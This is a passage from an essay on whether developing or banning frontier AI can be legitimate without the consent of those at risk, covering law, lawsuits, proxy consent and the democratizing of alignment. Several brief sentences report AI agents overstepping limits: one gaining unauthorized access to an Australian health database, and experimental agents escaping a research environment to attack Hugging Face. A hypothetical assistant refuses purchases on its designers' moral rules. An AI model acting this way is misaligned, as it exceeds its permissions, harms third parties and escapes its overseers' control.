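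There may be a legal basis for some such limit. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, a government could breach its duty by approving a dangerous system, even if the system was popular. But they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is disputed, and it doesn't set a numerical limit.

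### People in other countries

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even if every one of them approved a frontier model, about 96 percent of the people it might endanger would be left out.

A government can protect its people from an ordinary foreign product by banning it, as France can with an American drug. A ban doesn't protect them from an AI system that gets out of its developer's control. The nonprofits behind the November complaint cite news reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australia could have suffered that intrusion even if it had banned the sale of the model.

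In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific, whose fallout reached their territory. The court told France to avoid such tests while it considered the case, but France carried on, exposing both countries to a danger they had objected to but could not refuse. In 1974 the court dropped the case because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

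Another reply is that holding back could be worse for everybody if a rival goes ahead. President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. If he is right, an American ban might expose Americans to a Chinese system they had no say in either. But this is a better argument for an agreement that limits both countries than for one country's right to endanger the rest. Even that agreement would bind only the states that signed it, and some of those governments don't answer to their own people.

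### Patients who would die waiting

Delay can also cause deaths, and nobody asks the people who would die for their consent either. Suppose advanced AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. A five-year ban would then lead to five million deaths that those treatments would have prevented. On average, the ban would still save more people than it killed if it lowered the chance that AI kills eight billion people by more than about 1 in 1,600.

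That calculation adds up small risks to many people, which Scanlon's test doesn't allow. A patient whom the treatment would save from a fatal disease faces near-certain death under the ban, while everyone else faces an extra risk of 1 in 1,600 without it. If we compare complaints one person at a time, before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen, the patient's is the strongest. So the test that protected the residents of the affected street may count against delay.

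Supporters of a ban can answer that the patient would miss a benefit, whereas the developer would put other people in danger. The patient can accept that risk personally but not on the neighbors' behalf. This answer is reasonable but a little too quick, because a ban actively stops a developer from offering a treatment that the patient wants, rather than merely failing to help.

Many signatories of the Statement think the choice is avoidable. They want AI tools built for particular purposes, such as curing diseases, without superintelligence. If such tools can deliver most of the treatments, the patients' complaint is much weaker. Nobody knows how much medicine would gain from more general systems, and a patient with a year to live cannot wait long for the answer.

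Supporters also point out that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can lift a ban. However, the deaths of patients while the ban is in force are also irreversible.

The public seems to take both sides seriously. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 83 percent of respondents to a Bryson Gillette poll called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, meaning systems about as capable as skilled human professionals. Yet 57 percent thought nobody should develop it at all, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Most respondents were presumably not dying of a disease AI might soon cure. If a healthy majority votes for delay, it burdens a sick minority, so the objection to majority rule applies here too. A government that imposes a ban should at least review it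 on a fixed date and spend more on medical research in the meantime.

Some people affected by delay have a weaker complaint. In September 2026, paying users of AI chatbots sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They didn't object to a company slowing down on its own. A less capable chatbot is a much smaller loss than a missed cure, and avoiding that loss could hardly justify risking anyone's life.

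### Government approval as consent by proxy

Three proposals before the US Congress would give the government a larger part in deciding which frontier models go ahead. None had become law by December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

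- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

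The government has already acted without a new law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

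A residents' association that consents on behalf of a street needs a defined group, a mandate, independent information and the power to refuse. If the US government approves an AI's action, its approval could at best count as the consent of the American public. Foreigners, children and future people have no vote, though the risks fall on them too.

Elections give the government a vague mandate because people vote on many issues at once. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought that either party was better at handling AI, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. The Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, won back control of Congress in November, so voters may have influenced the next law, but voters had no comparable way to influence the models that came out in the summer. Representatives are also open to capture by a few wealthy companies that have a great deal to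 gain from their support.

The public has worse information. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model assists with a cyberattack could help attackers. But people who don't know what the government tests for, or how much risk it accepts, can't judge whether it represents them well.

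The June withdrawal showed that the government can refuse. If it does nothing under a voluntary framework, a company can release its model once the access period ends, so silence has the same effect as approval. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, the model would have to wait for approval. This is closer to a consent rule, which also treats silence as refusal. But a citizen who disagreed with an approval still couldn't block it, except by helping to elect different officials.

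Approval before release may also come too late. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A rule about releases wouldn't have stopped the agents, because they were still experimental, but evaluators inside the company might have. For the most serious risks, the government would need to decide whether to approve training or testing before it begins, just as Ben's agent should ask Maya before it cancels the seat.

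### Asking a court instead

Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing the most advanced models further.

The nonprofits base their case on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, rather than on anyone's lack of consent. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, or harm to public health and enjoyment. The practices they call unlawful include *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and deploying systems that can escape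 their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Unlike a consent rule, nuisance law can protect a whole community without a list of its members. The court would ask whether the companies' conduct unreasonably harms the public, not whether each person agreed to it. But the nonprofits must still show that they have suffered a loss themselves. They claim that the danger forced them to divert resources from other work, which is an odd fit with a complaint mainly about the possible death of everyone.

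Nobody elected these nonprofits to speak for the public. California's attorney general, who is elected, brought a separate nuisance suit against OpenAI in the name of the state's people (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, November 17, 2026), but Californians are only about 0.5 percent of humanity. If the nonprofits win, a state judge will have halted five developers while others remain free to continue, and patients who want faster treatments may never have had a chance to be heard.

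Lawsuits can change what companies do before any court rules. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Without a vote, a new law or anyone's consent, OpenAI then announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

### Whose values the system follows

In October 2026, eight states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to act on the intended goals and rules. People disagree about values, so someone has to decide which ones the system should follow.

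Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* whether the affected public must make that choice or whether experts could. Some people defend democratic control because they think it works better, while others think a system without it lacks legitimacy, however well it behaves.

The claim that deciding by vote works better often relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each person's chance is 40 percent, that figure falls to about 2 percent. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters influence one another, that the theorem could also support deciding by a panel of experts, and that questions of value may have no single right answer. A simpler argument is that people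 know their own interests better than experts do, but people sometimes vote against those interests.

The claim about legitimacy concerns coercion. An AI assistant might, for example, refuse to buy meat because its designers disapprove. Defenders of democracy would have to show that such rules can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid or justify it some other way.

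Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. If you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself, nobody has coerced you, so keeping several differently aligned systems available might solve the problem without a vote. Experts could also choose rules by weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be right. A democratic procedure relies on values such as equality that some participants may reject, and people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide a system. Steingrüber and Baum favor combining expert judgment with public participation, and preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable.

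Their answer works better for shopping assistants than for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Someone who dislikes one assistant's rules can switch to another, but switching doesn't protect anyone from a system that might kill people who have never used it. More such systems could increase the danger. The republican complaint about being at someone else's mercy fits this case better than the complaint about coercion, because the developer endangers people without necessarily stopping them from doing anything.

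The dispute also affects how to read the Statement on Superintelligence. If public control is valuable only for its results, public buy-in adds little once scientists agree that a system is safe, except as a check on the scientists. If legitimacy requires public control, a company would need public authorization even for a perfectly controllable superintelligence, because it would still be choosing how everyone else's world changes. When some danger remains, Starr's division of labor sensibly combines the two views. Scientists would estimate the chance of disaster, and the public would decide how much of that risk to accept, within limits that protect people who vote no.
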